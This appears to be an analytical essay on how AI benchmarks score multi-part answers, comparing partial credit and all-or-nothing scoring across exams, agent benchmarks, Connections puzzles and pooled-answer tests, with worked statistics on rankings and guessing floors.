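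Sonnet 5 got 22 statements wrong, and its average mark depends on how those errors were spread across questions. If each error fell in a different question, each would cost half a point and the average would be 0.869, the lowest possible. If the errors covered every statement in five questions and half of those in a sixth, the average would be 0.932, the highest possible. Sonnet 5's actual average of 0.881 is near the bottom of this range and close to the 0.875 expected if errors were independent. Its accuracy and the marking scale are therefore enough to explain its low mark.

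Guessing accounts for part of the difference between the rules. Someone who flips a coin for each statement expects

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) / 16 = 0.306

per question on the ministry's scale, where the multipliers count the ways of getting zero to four statements right. This guessing floor lies between the 0.0625 of all-or-nothing scoring and the 0.5 of proportional credit. A common adjustment subtracts the floor from the score and divides by one minus the floor, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect answer still scores 1. Qwen3.5-27B's raw scores are 0.926 under proportional credit, 0.884 on the official scale and 0.810 under all-or-nothing scoring. After the adjustment they are 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80, so about half of the spread disappears.

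A guesser who knows the patterns in the ministry's answer keys can score higher than one who flips a coin. In mathematics, statement (a) was true in all 96 questions in the published keys, which cover many versions of each exam. Across subjects, the most common answer pattern was true, true, false, false, which was correct for 14.5% of questions, compared with 6.25% if all 16 patterns were equally common. Nguyen and colleagues answered every four-statement question in 20 exams this way and scored higher than coin flips would on 18 of them. The highest score was about 2.4 out of 4 points.

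On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and the fixed answer each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model had 3, 2, 3 and 3 correct on the four questions, and the fixed answer had 2, 4, 1 and 4. Their totals depend entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Qwen3.5-27B | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional credit | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Vietnam's official scale | 1.75 | 2.35 |
| Half-point scale | 1.50 | 2.00 |
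| All-or-nothing | 0 | 2.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the official scale as a way for an institution to withhold marks for knowledge it can't rely on. In this example, the scale gave the higher mark to an answer that involved no knowledge, which can happen when there are only four questions. Over all 84 questions, the model got 68 fully right, and the fixed answer would have been extremely unlikely to come close.

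The ministry publishes how many candidates earned each mark, so Nguyen and colleagues could calculate the share of human candidates a model beat. On the 2025 history exam, which had 481,293 candidates, Qwen3.5-27B was at the 90th percentile under proportional credit and at the 77th under the official rules.

They connect this fall to a shortfall of 0.042 points, but that figure is the model's average over all subjects. The history shortfall must have been different, because 0.042 would come to 0.17 of a point on four history questions, and no set of answers can produce that total when each question loses 0, 0.15 or 0.25. Near the middle of the distribution, a step of 0.25 on the exam's scale can move a candidate several percentile places, so the 13 places reflect how close together the candidates' marks were as well as the scoring rule. In mathematics that year, the same model earned full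 marks and beat 99.95% of candidates.

### Changes at the top of the ranking

A more lenient rule changed the leader on INS-ActBench, the benchmark of actuarial work. Chen and colleagues scored 1,149 case questions by exact match and then gave half credit to incomplete selections. Each half-credited answer adds half a point to the total, so twice a model's gain is the share of questions on which it earned half credit:

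| Model | Exact match | With half credit | Share of half-credited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3% | 64.3% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 69.5% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6% | 62.1% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.2% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 40.0% | 40% |

Under exact match, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by nine questions out of 1,149, which is well within noise. With half credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 5.2 percentage points, or about three standard errors if the questions are independent. Many questions share a case, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain the lead. The results suggest that the two models are about equally good at finding the complete answer and that Gemini 3.1 Pro is more often partly right when it fails.

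The two smaller Qwen models nearly tie under exact match but are almost nine points apart under half credit. Qwen3-14B was given shortened case files because it couldn't process the full ones, which makes the two models hard to compare. This doesn't affect the comparison of scoring rules, because Chen and colleagues applied both rules to the same answers.

The case questions also make up a third of the benchmark's main total, where GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 72.9 to 72.7. If half-credit scores replaced the exact-match ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro would lead by 77.3 to 75.6. The human experts averaged 79.6% on a sample of case questions, but they were scored only by exact match. Comparing that figure with a model's half-credit score would understate the gap, because the experts would presumably gain from half credit too.

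Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, compares two scores for agents that carry out banking work, such as settling a loan or paying suppliers. Four models attempted 50 tasks eight times each. In the 25 single-turn tasks the agent gets one assignment, and in the 25 multi-turn tasks a simulated bank manager answers questions, approves payments and changes the instructions. The reward for an attempt is a weighted share of the requirements met, with a gate that sets it to 0 if any mandatory requirement fails. A full pass requires every applicable scored requirement. Each model made 200 attempts in each setting:

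| Model | Single-turn mean reward | Single-turn full passes | Multi-turn mean reward | Multi-turn full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 110 | 0.439 | 85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 77 | 0.510 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 84 | 0.538 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 68 | 0.426 | 73 |

On single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon ranks second by mean reward, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second by full passes. Gemini had 28 attempts that passed the gate but missed something else, compared with four for Opus. Those 28 attempts averaged a reward of about 0.91. The gate removes most attempts with serious failures, so the remaining partial credit goes mainly to near misses like these.

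The two scores rank Gemini and Opus in opposite order on one multi-turn task, which involves a seasonal loan. Gemini averaged 0.922 over eight attempts without a single full pass, while Opus had four full passes but averaged 0.856. Gemini passed every automatic check, and these checks make up half of the reward. A language model judges the other half. There, Gemini failed a criterion about accurate status reports (10% of that half) in all eight attempts and one about recording instructions (15%) in three. Five attempts therefore earned 0.95 and three earned 0.875.

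These reversals don't establish that one model is better than another. Rupawalla resampled whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty, and the intervals are wide. Gemini's single-turn mean reward could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.66, and Opus's from 0.28 to 0.60. After a correction for the study's 24 comparisons, only three differences remained conclusive. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Grok 4.7 and Opus in single-turn mean reward and beat Grok in single-turn full passes. No multi-turn difference was conclusive.

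The choice of judge also affected the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the main results, and Rupawalla then had Opus judge the same saved attempts. With Opus as judge, Gemini overtook Opus in multi-turn mean reward, 0.571 to 0.566, but Opus kept its lead in full passes.

An evaluator can also treat the eight attempts at a task as its parts and choose a rule for combining them. Grok passed 22 of the 25 multi-turn tasks at least once, more than any other model, but never passed the same task all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 14 tasks at least once, but it passed five of them every time. Opus had the most full passes overall. GPT-6.1 Sol's passes were clearly clustered, as it could do some tasks reliably and others not at all. It passed 42.5% of its attempts, so if the results were independent, it would pass all eight attempts on about 0.1% of tasks, but it did so on 20%.

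The three headline counts for SlopCodeBench also have three different leaders. As *SlopCodeBench* (2026) explains, the benchmark makes coding agents extend their own programs as the requirements grow. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page reports three percentages. A strict solve requires the agent to solve the checkpoint and all the earlier ones in the same problem, an isolated solve requires it to pass the tests for that checkpoint only, and a core solve requires just the core tests. The percentages correspond to these numbers of checkpoints:

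| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 32 | 62 | 136 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 28 | 63 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 28 | 58 | 145 |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra on both looser counts, but Opus 5.5 leads on core solves. Snorkel AI orders the table by isolated solves, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears first. A run of GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the second-highest number of strict solves, 30, but appears twelfth.

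These leads are all too small to trust. The lead over the next-best run on the leaderboard is two checkpoints on the strict count, one on the isolated count and three on the core count. GPT-6 Sol's strict count was four lower at extra-high effort than at medium effort, so changing one model's settings can move the count by more than the leader's margin. The standard error of each strict count is about five if the checkpoints are treated as independent. Checkpoints within a problem clearly aren't independent, because one early failure rules out strict solves for the rest of the problem.

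The differences between the three counts are much too large to be noise. GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of checkpoints by the core tests, 32% by all of the checkpoint's own tests and 16% by the strict rule. By the strict rule, the agent had a fully working program, with no earlier failures, at about one stage in six, though someone who read only the core figure would think it could handle most stages of a growing program. When *SlopCodeBench* appeared in March 2026, the best strict rate was 14.8% and no agent had solved a whole problem.

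Judging which scoring rule ranks models correctly takes an outside standard. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tries using models' ranks on LLM Arena, a site where people choose between models' replies. It compares six scoring schemes on three benchmarks and 31 models. The scheme that best predicted the Arena ranks was one in which the model keeps answering until it is correct. This standard has a weakness for technical work, because people may prefer a wrong reply. The schemes also use different prompts, which changed the models' answers, so the comparison measures both how models behave under a scheme and how the scheme scores them. For example, GPT-5 models rarely declined to answer, while Command-R+ often did.

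### When partial credit is lower than the strict score

Mean proportional credit can't be lower than the all-correct rate if both are calculated from the same part-by-part marks on the same answers, which gives a simple check on published results. This holds even if items have different numbers of parts, because it is true of each item separately. The same is true of the mean score under any other rule that gives 1 to a perfect answer and never gives less than 0.

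Part accuracy can fall below the all-correct rate if it pools parts from items with different numbers of parts. Suppose a model gets a one-part item right and all nine parts of another item wrong. Its all-correct rate and mean proportional credit are both 0.5, but its part accuracy is 0.1. Scores can also fall below the all-correct rate under rules with negative marks and under GIM's confidence-weighted formula, which can give a perfect answer less than 1.

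The results in *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) fail this check. The benchmark has 105 scenes in a physics simulator, where a model can push objects and take measurements before it answers. Some scenes ask for several numbers. *PhysMent* reports both strict pass-or-fail accuracy and graded correctness, which gives these scenes the fraction of sub-answers within tolerance. GLM-5 has a strict accuracy of 45.2% but a graded correctness of 0.351. Kimi K-2.5, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek R1 also have lower graded scores than strict ones.

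Chan and colleagues say that the graded and strict columns should be expected to differ because GLM-5 often gets the final value right but misses intermediate sub-answers. Missing sub-answers can't lower a graded score below an all-correct rate, because an answer with a missing part would also fail the strict test. The explanation makes sense only if the strict column passes some incomplete answers.

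The published formula for the strict column appears to let some incomplete answers pass. It accepts any number within 5% of the key, but also any answer contained in the key. One scene requires two angular velocities and two energies, and its key is "4.0, 79.6, 6.0, 179.0". A model that submitted only "179.0" would pass, because the key contains that text, but would earn 0.25 in the graded column. So for scenes with several answers, the column described as strict is more lenient than the graded one.

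The gap may have a second cause. Chan and colleagues changed 150 answers (about 5% of all runs in the study) from fail to pass after deciding that the matcher had been too literal, for example about rounding or the name of an object. They don't specify whether both columns include these changes. If only the pass-or-fail column does, the changes would widen the gap for any model that benefited from them.

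GLM-5's average strict score exceeds its average graded score by 0.101. The two scores can differ by at most 1 on any run, so if both averages cover the same runs, at least one run in ten must have passed the strict test without earning full graded credit.

The mismatch also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 is sixth of seven by strict accuracy, at 40.7%, and third by graded correctness, at 0.503. If both scores covered the same parts of each answer, this would suggest that the model often gets most of an answer right but seldom all of it. In PhysMent, it could equally mean that the other models submitted more incomplete answers that the strict test passed. The saved answers could be used to tell which explanation is right, because each scene that passed the strict test with less than full graded credit would show which score was wrong.

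## Answers made of groups that depend on each other

When the parts of an answer depend on each other, some scores are impossible, a single mistake affects more than one part, and an answer can break the rules of the puzzle. For example, a model that sorts 16 words into four groups of four can't get exactly three groups right, because three correct groups leave only the words of the fourth. If the model were judging four separate statements instead, it could get any number of them right.

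The best-known example is Connections, a daily puzzle that the New York Times launched in 2023. Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, reproduce one with this solution:

| Colour | Link | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow (easiest) | Conformists | FOLLOWERS, LEMMINGS, PUPPETS, SHEEP |
| Green | Company ownership offers | EQUITY, OPTIONS, SHARES, STOCKS |
| Blue | U.S. cities | BILLINGS, BUFFALO, MOBILE, PHOENIX |
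| Purple (hardest) | What "digs" might mean | APARTMENT, INSULTS, LIKES, SHOVELS |

The player sees the words jumbled, without the links. The puzzle's editor chooses some words to suggest false groups, and here FOLLOWERS, LIKES and SHARES suggest social media. In the newspaper's version, the player submits one group at a time, and the fourth wrong guess ends the game. Benchmarks often require all four groups at once. A valid answer uses every word exactly once, in four groups of four, so it can have zero, one, two or four groups right.

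### What one swap costs

Suppose a model swaps the two animals, putting BUFFALO with the conformists and SHEEP with the cities. The answer scores 87.5% if the harness counts words (14 of 16 correct), 50% if it counts groups (two of four correct), and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring.

The smallest mistake a valid answer can contain is a swap of two words between groups, because a word that enters the wrong group has to displace another. Any mistake therefore makes at least two groups wrong. If the model moves one word from each of the four groups into the next, it places 12 words correctly but scores 0% by groups. If it instead mixes two groups half and half and gets the other two right, it also places 12 words correctly but scores 50% by groups.

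Counting words is more generous, but the harness must first decide which proposed group corresponds to which correct one, because the groups in an answer have no fixed labels. It presumably chooses the pairing that matches the most words. The 24 possible pairings match four words on average, so the best one always matches at least four. Even the worst valid answer, in which every group contains one word from each correct group, therefore scores 25%.

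### What a random grouping earns

Quoraishee (2025), in *New York Times' Connections*, a talk by a games developer at the newspaper, gives the number of ways to divide the words. There are 16! orders in which to write them down. The order within each group doesn't matter, and neither does the order of the groups, so the number of different groupings is

16! / ((4!)<sup>4</sup> × 4!) = 2,627,625

The same calculation gives 5,775 groupings for 12 words and 35 for eight. From these three numbers it is possible to count the groupings that earn each score:

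| Groups right | Number of groupings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,604,732 |
| 1 | 22,688 |
| 2 | 204 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |

For example, 204 possible answers have exactly two groups right, because there are six ways to choose those two groups and 34 wrong ways to arrange the other eight words.

There are 1,820 ways to pick four words from 16, and four of them are correct groups, so each group in a random answer has a 4/1820 chance of being right. A random answer of four groups therefore has 16/1820, or about 0.009, correct groups on average. The expected score from guessing is about 0.2% under proportional credit and almost exactly zero under all-or-nothing scoring.

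Blind guessing therefore doesn't distort scores here, but elimination does. A model that is sure of two groups has a 1 in 35 chance of guessing the other two, and one that is sure of three gets the fourth without knowing what links its words. Proportional credit then gives 0.25 for knowing one group, just over 0.5 for knowing two and 1 for knowing three, so knowing the third group adds almost half the total score.

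### The 2024 study of 438 games

Samadarshi and colleagues gave 438 puzzles, published between June 2023 and August 2024, to five leading models of the time. The prompt contained three solved examples and asked for all four groups in a single attempt. They counted the correct groups, for a score from 0 to 4, and an appendix lists how often each model earned each score:

| Groups right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
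|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 112 | 146 | 161 | 185 |
| 1 | 138 | 140 | 150 | 153 | 149 |
| 2 | 117 | 111 | 93 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 79 | 65 | 47 | 24 | 21 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 18% of the puzzles and averaged 1.69 groups, or 42% under proportional credit. The five models finish in the same order under both rules.

The row for three groups ought to be empty, but it contains 42 answers, all invalid. Samadarshi and colleagues explain that Claude repeated or omitted words, although the prompt's "most important rule" was not to repeat any. The total number of invalid answers is at least 42, because an answer with a repeated word can also have two, one or no groups right.

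Human players couldn't make this mistake, because their screen showed each of the 16 words once, with a menu for choosing its group, so they couldn't repeat a word or leave one out. On the 100 puzzles that 12 novices played, whether the novices or Claude did better depends on the scoring rule. The novices solved 18 puzzles to Claude's 12, but Claude averaged 1.52 correct groups per puzzle to their 1.37. Three of Claude's answers had exactly three groups right. Claude would still have led on groups if the harness had given those answers 0, and the novices would still have led on puzzles if it had counted them as solved. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The five experts were clearly better than Claude, solving 32 of their 50 puzzles, while Claude solved 10 of the same 50.

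A second score, from 0 to 10, weights the groups by difficulty: 1 point for yellow, 2 for green, 3 for blue and 4 for purple. The swap of SHEEP and BUFFALO spoils the yellow and blue groups and leaves 6 points. A swap between blue and purple would leave 3 points, and one between yellow and green would leave 7. The weights reward a model for finding difficult links, but a total of 3 could mean either the blue group alone or both of the easier ones. The weights also don't correct for elimination. A player who sees the three easier links earns 6 points for them and another 4 for the purple group, which is made up of the remaining words.

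Samadarshi and colleagues also had a person check whether the models had named the right link for each correct group. By this stricter count, Claude got all four groups right in 23 puzzles instead of 79, and exactly three right in 53. At most 17 of those 53 can be the invalid answers in the table, so in at least 36 of the 79 puzzles it solved, Claude explained three groups acceptably but not the fourth. Finding the last group by elimination would produce this pattern, but a model can also find a group for a good reason and describe it badly. Asking for the links is a more informative test, but it needs a judge, and the game doesn't require players to name the links.

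### Repeated, missing and invented words

A harness needs a policy for invalid answers, and this policy can matter more than whether scoring is proportional or all-or-nothing. Suppose a model gets the yellow, green and blue groups right and gives INSULTS, LIKES, SHOVELS and SHARES as the last group. The answer is invalid because it uses SHARES twice and leaves out APARTMENT.

| Policy | Groups credited |
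|---|---|
| Reject the whole answer | 0 |
| Cancel every group that contains a repeated word | 2 |
| Credit each correct group | 3 |
| Repair the answer by replacing one SHARES with APARTMENT | 2 or 4 |

The repair has two possible results because SHARES appears in two groups, and nothing in the answer indicates which one it should be removed from. A harness that uses the answer key to decide is solving part of the puzzle for the model. An omission is easier to repair, because if the model lists 15 different words in three groups of four and one of three, the missing word can only go in the group of three.

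If a harness had counted all 17 of Claude's three-group answers as solutions, Claude's solve rate would have risen from 18.0% to 21.9%. The same change would have raised Gemini's from 5.5% to 7.8%, a much larger proportional increase. The order of the five models would have stayed the same.

Giving credit for each correct group can reward a model for breaking the rules, though it seems the most natural form of partial credit. Suppose a model has identified one group and three words of a second, has two equally likely candidates for the fourth word, and can only guess the rest. If it picks one candidate and completes a valid answer at random, it can expect about 1.5 correct groups. If it submits both versions of the second group, it is certain to get two. It could hedge even more if the harness accepted more than four groups.

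Rejecting every invalid answer removes this advantage, but it also discards three sound groups because of one mistake. Cancelling only the groups in conflict is a good compromise. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a related task, where a model matches questions to a shared list of answers. If the model gives the same answer to two questions, both are marked wrong, because at most one could be right. In the Connections example, the hedging model would lose both versions of its uncertain group and keep only the group it was sure of.

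Invented words are a separate problem. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, tested GPT-4 on similar puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. With the prompt they considered best, 6.6% of its groups contained a word that wasn't in the puzzle, and 4.4% had the wrong format. Their code cuts or pads each answer to four groups, so a model can't gain by listing extra ones. A group with an invented word needs no special rule because it can't match the key, but a harness does need a rule for whether to accept a misspelling of a word in the puzzle.

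Whatever the policy, a harness should also report the share of invalid answers. A model may lose points because it can't find the links or because it finds them but loses track of the words, and an average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Smaller puzzles and trick words

LiveBench, a general benchmark that replaces its questions regularly, contains a Connections task with 50 puzzles. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, wanted a single answer from each model, without the retries of the original game. To make up for the extra difficulty, they used eight words in 15 of the puzzles, 12 words in another 15 and the full 16 in only 20. The score for a puzzle is the fraction of groups that are right, which has different consequences at each size:

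| Words | Possible scores for a valid answer | Loss from one swap | Guessing floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1/35 |
| 12 | 0, 1/3, 1 | 2/3 | 1/165 |
| 16 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/455 |

When a puzzle has two groups, neither can be right unless the other is, so proportional credit and all-or-nothing scoring give the same score. Smaller puzzles are easier to solve, but a near miss loses a larger share of the credit. A model that made exactly one swap in every puzzle would place 84% of the words correctly and score 30%. The floor for the whole task is about 1.1%, most of which comes from the eight-word puzzles.

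The prompt asks for all the words in one list, in bold, separated by commas and ordered by group. Nothing in the list marks where a group ends. If the harness cuts the list after every fourth word and a model leaves out the first word, every later group shifts by one place and is wrong. In the study of 438 games, the prompt asked for each group on its own labelled line, so an omission affects only one group.

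White and colleagues try to accept any format a human reader would understand. They regularly inspect samples of answers marked wrong, and they changed several scoring functions in the first month after release, when new models replied in ways the code didn't handle. After such changes, they rescore every model's answers. According to the project page, LiveBench (2024), the team removed a reasoning task in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing had produced misleading results. Neither account mentions a fix to the Connections task.

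Reusing a benchmark's scoring code doesn't guarantee the same scores. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* describes a version of the benchmark for UK AISI's harness that uses LiveBench's own scoring functions. GPT-4o mini averaged 26.8% across the three language tasks (Connections, correcting typos and putting film plots in order) in this version, compared with 36.1% in LiveBench's records. The documentation doesn't explain the gap. If it came entirely from one task, that task's score would have differed by about 28 percentage points. The two scores come from separate runs of the model, so the difference may be in the answers rather than the marking. On an earlier set of questions, two older models scored within a percentage point of LiveBench's records.

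Lech Mazur's benchmark of Connections puzzles also gives partial credit. Originally, a model that found three groups automatically had the fourth, because only four words were left. Mazur later made the benchmark harder by adding trick words that belong to no group. If a puzzle has four trick words, a model that has found three groups still has eight words left, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. A valid answer can now have exactly three groups right, so that score no longer means the answer is invalid.

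Trick words also make a smaller mistake possible. A model can replace one correct word with a trick word and spoil only one group, whereas swapping words between groups spoils two. This makes proportional credit a finer measure. Trick words are hard to choose, however, because one that happens to fit a group gives the puzzle a second solution, which the harness would mark wrong.

### Measures from cluster analysis

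The *Only Connect* puzzles, called walls, have the same form as Connections. Alavi Naeini and colleagues collected 618 of them and used 494 for testing. They report the number of walls solved, the number of correct groups and four statistical measures for comparing groupings. Two of these, the Fowlkes–Mallows score and the adjusted Rand index, count pairs of words.

Sixteen words form 120 pairs, and the key puts 24 of those pairs in the same group. After one swap, 18 of the 24 are still together. For a valid answer, the Fowlkes–Mallows score is simply the share that survives, here 18/24, or 0.75. A random grouping keeps 4.8 of the pairs together on average and so scores 0.2. For a valid answer, the adjusted Rand index is the same share after the adjustment for guessing used above on the Vietnamese exam scores:

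(18 − 4.8) / (24 − 4.8) = 0.69

Both measures give the swap a fairly high score, and neither requires matching each proposed group to a correct one. Reporting both adds nothing, because when every group has four words, the adjusted Rand index is always 1.25 times the Fowlkes–Mallows score minus 0.25. The two can't rank models differently unless some answers are invalid. The published averages fit this formula closely. The remaining two measures, adjusted mutual information and the Wasserstein distance, are calculated differently.

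Pair counting is most useful for weak systems. Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested 11 older methods that represent each word as a list of numbers and group the words whose numbers are closest. Ten of them solved no walls, so the solve count couldn't separate them. They got between 22 and 89 of the 1,976 groups right, while random answers would average about four, and their adjusted Rand indices ranged from 0.06 to 0.16.

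For GPT-4, the best prompt depended on the measure. With three solved examples in the prompt, it got 272 groups right and solved five walls. With five examples, it got 269 groups right and solved seven walls. The three-example prompt also did better on three of the four statistical measures. These differences are too small to be meaningful. With either prompt, GPT-4 did far worse than the show's contestants, who solved 285 walls and found 1,405 groups.

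The totals can also reveal invalid answers. A valid answer that doesn't solve the wall has at most two groups right, so a model that solves *S* of *W* walls can have at most

4*S* + 2(*W* − *S*) = 2*W* + 2*S*

correct groups. Alavi Naeini and colleagues made an easier dataset without false trails, and with five examples GPT-4 solved 298 of those walls and got 1,584 groups right. If this dataset also has 494 walls, the limit is exactly 1,584. Either GPT-4 got precisely two groups right in every one of the 196 walls it failed, or some of its answers were invalid and had three right. The second explanation is much more likely. It would also help to explain why GPT-4 solved 471 of these walls with no examples and far fewer with some, since repeated or missing words may have cost it solutions that it had nearly found.

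### Questions that share a pool of answers

Dependence between parts can also be useful. In September 2026, Eltahir and colleagues introduced answer pooling to make old multiple-choice benchmarks harder. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, put all the options into one list, and ask the model to assign an answer to each question without using any option twice. Five questions with four options each become one item with five parts and 20 options.

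If the pool contained only the five correct answers, it would have the same weakness as Connections. Four right answers would force the fifth, and a guesser would get everything right once in 120 attempts. The 15 wrong options prevent this, much as Mazur's trick words do. The chance of guessing all five is

1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1 / 1,860,480

compared with 1 in 1,024 when the model answers the same questions separately.

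Eltahir and colleagues report both part accuracy and the all-correct rate, and they compare each with ordinary multiple choice on the same questions. Four of their 11 models did as follows on QuALITY, a test of reading long articles:

| Model | Part accuracy, separate | Part accuracy, pooled | All-correct rate, separate | All-correct rate, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.787 | 0.683 |
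| Qwen3-32B | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.380 | 0.173 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.283 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.217 | 0.073 |

They interpret the lost part accuracy as credit the models had earned by ruling out the wrong options written for each question. A control experiment supports this. When they replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other articles, all 11 models did at least as well as on separate questions, so the longer list and more complicated reply don't explain the loss.

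Their evidence on rankings is less convincing. They point out that gpt-oss-120b leads Gemma 3 12B on separate questions but falls behind it when the options are pooled. The pooled gap is 0.021, but they say that building the pools with a different random seed can move scores by up to 0.03 and that they don't interpret smaller differences. The two models tie on the pooled all-correct rate.

The parts of a pooled item depend on each other less than the groups in Connections do. If the five answers were independent, Gemini's pooled accuracy of 0.923 would give an all-correct rate of 0.923<sup>5</sup>, or 0.670, and the actual rate was 0.683. This matters for the claim that larger pools can keep a benchmark difficult as models improve. When Eltahir and colleagues raised the number of questions per item from three to six, Qwen3-32B's all-correct rate fell from 0.348 to 0.090, while its part accuracy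 fell only from 0.695 to 0.639. If its part accuracy had stayed at 0.695, independent errors would still have reduced the all-correct rate to about 0.11. Most of the fall came from requiring six right answers instead of three, and an evaluator could get that effect by grouping the original questions without pooling them.

Pooling can also create errors in the answer key, because an option written for one question may correctly answer another. Eltahir and colleagues had three models check QuALITY for such cases and flagged a question when two of them named an alternative answer. They flagged only 7.5% of the questions, but these were spread over 83 of the 300 items (28%). Under all-or-nothing scoring, one doubtful part can make the whole item a false fail. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an all-correct rate of 0.562 on the items with no flagged question, which implies a rate of about 0.41 on the others.

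## When all-or-nothing is right and when partial credit is

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic argues for partial credit using the example of an AI support agent that identifies a customer's problem and verifies their identity, but never processes the refund they asked for. Anthropic calls such an agent "meaningfully better than one that fails immediately". It is better for the developer, who can see which step to work on next. But the customer still has no refund, so a manager deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised has good reason to count the attempt as a failure.

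### Answers that only count when complete

All-or-nothing scoring is most clearly right when an incomplete result is useless. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Suppose a fault makes two tests fail while 98 others pass. Proportional credit would give 98% to an empty patch and 99% to a patch that fixed the fault but broke a feature covered by one other test, while all-or-nothing scoring gives both 0.

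In many tasks, partly correct work is still useful. Someone who reviews an agent's work may be able to finish the last step in a minute, and a wrong judgement on one of four exam statements doesn't make the other three judgements wrong. All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't measure harm, since a support agent that sends a refund to the wrong person gets the same 0 as one that does nothing.

Strict scoring also gives almost no credit for luck, since a model guessing at random on ten true/false statements gets them all right only about one time in a thousand. Adjusting a proportional score for guessing is an easier remedy, but it corrects only the average, and individual lucky guesses still earn credit.

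Perhaps the best argument for the strict rule is that its result is easy to interpret. An all-correct rate of 60% means the model finished 60% of the jobs, whereas a model with a mean proportional score of 0.6 may not have finished any. This reading depends on accurate marking and on an answer key that covers everything the job requires and nothing else. If a harness wrongly rejects 2% of correct parts, and these errors are independent, it fails 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, of perfect ten-part answers. Under proportional credit, the same fault would lower a perfect answer's score by 2% on average.

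### What partial credit can detect

All-or-nothing scoring can give every model a score near zero on a very hard benchmark. The table shows the expected all-correct rate, *a*<sup>10</sup>, for ten-part items with independent errors. The last column compares how many items an evaluator would need to detect the same small difference in part accuracy between two models.

| Part accuracy | All-correct rate | Items needed under all-or-nothing scoring, relative to proportional credit |
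|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 102 times as many |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 3.3 times |
| 0.85 | 0.197 | 2.3 times |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 1.3 times |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with ten independent parts. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that has a 50% chance of getting each part right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on the whole benchmark. A model with a 30% chance on each part will almost certainly score zero too, so all-or-nothing scoring usually can't separate the two. Proportional credit separates them easily, with scores of about 50% and 30%.

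The last column comes from comparing the random variation in each score with how quickly the score rises as the model improves. For items with *k* parts, the ratio is

(1 − *a*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (*k* *a*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (1 − *a*))

Partial credit therefore uses the data much better when models are weak, but the advantage nearly disappears when they are strong. The advantage usually shrinks further when errors cluster within items. If a model always gets all ten parts of an item right or all ten wrong, scoring the ten parts gives no more information than scoring one.

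Partial credit can also separate weak models for the wrong reason. If three of ten parts are simple formatting checks, a model can score 0.3 without any of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

To show where a task fails, the harness has to save its grade for every part, which it can do under either rule. People also often argue for partial credit on the grounds that it shows this, but a mean of 0.7 doesn't identify which parts went wrong.

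### Sudden jumps in ability

The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. As part accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, proportional credit rises by 15 percentage points and the all-correct rate by 49. An extra point of part accuracy adds about 1.3 points to the all-correct rate near 0.80 and 6.3 near 0.95. The all-correct rate hardly changes while part accuracy is below 0.50.

This matters for a dispute about "emergent abilities". Researchers introduced the term in 2022 for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If abilities do emerge this way, a dangerous one might appear without warning.

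In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. They applied the same formula to tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, but the expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises. A smooth improvement in *p* can therefore look like a leap under exact match but like steady progress when researchers count errors. They acknowledged that errors aren't independent and used the formula as an approximation.

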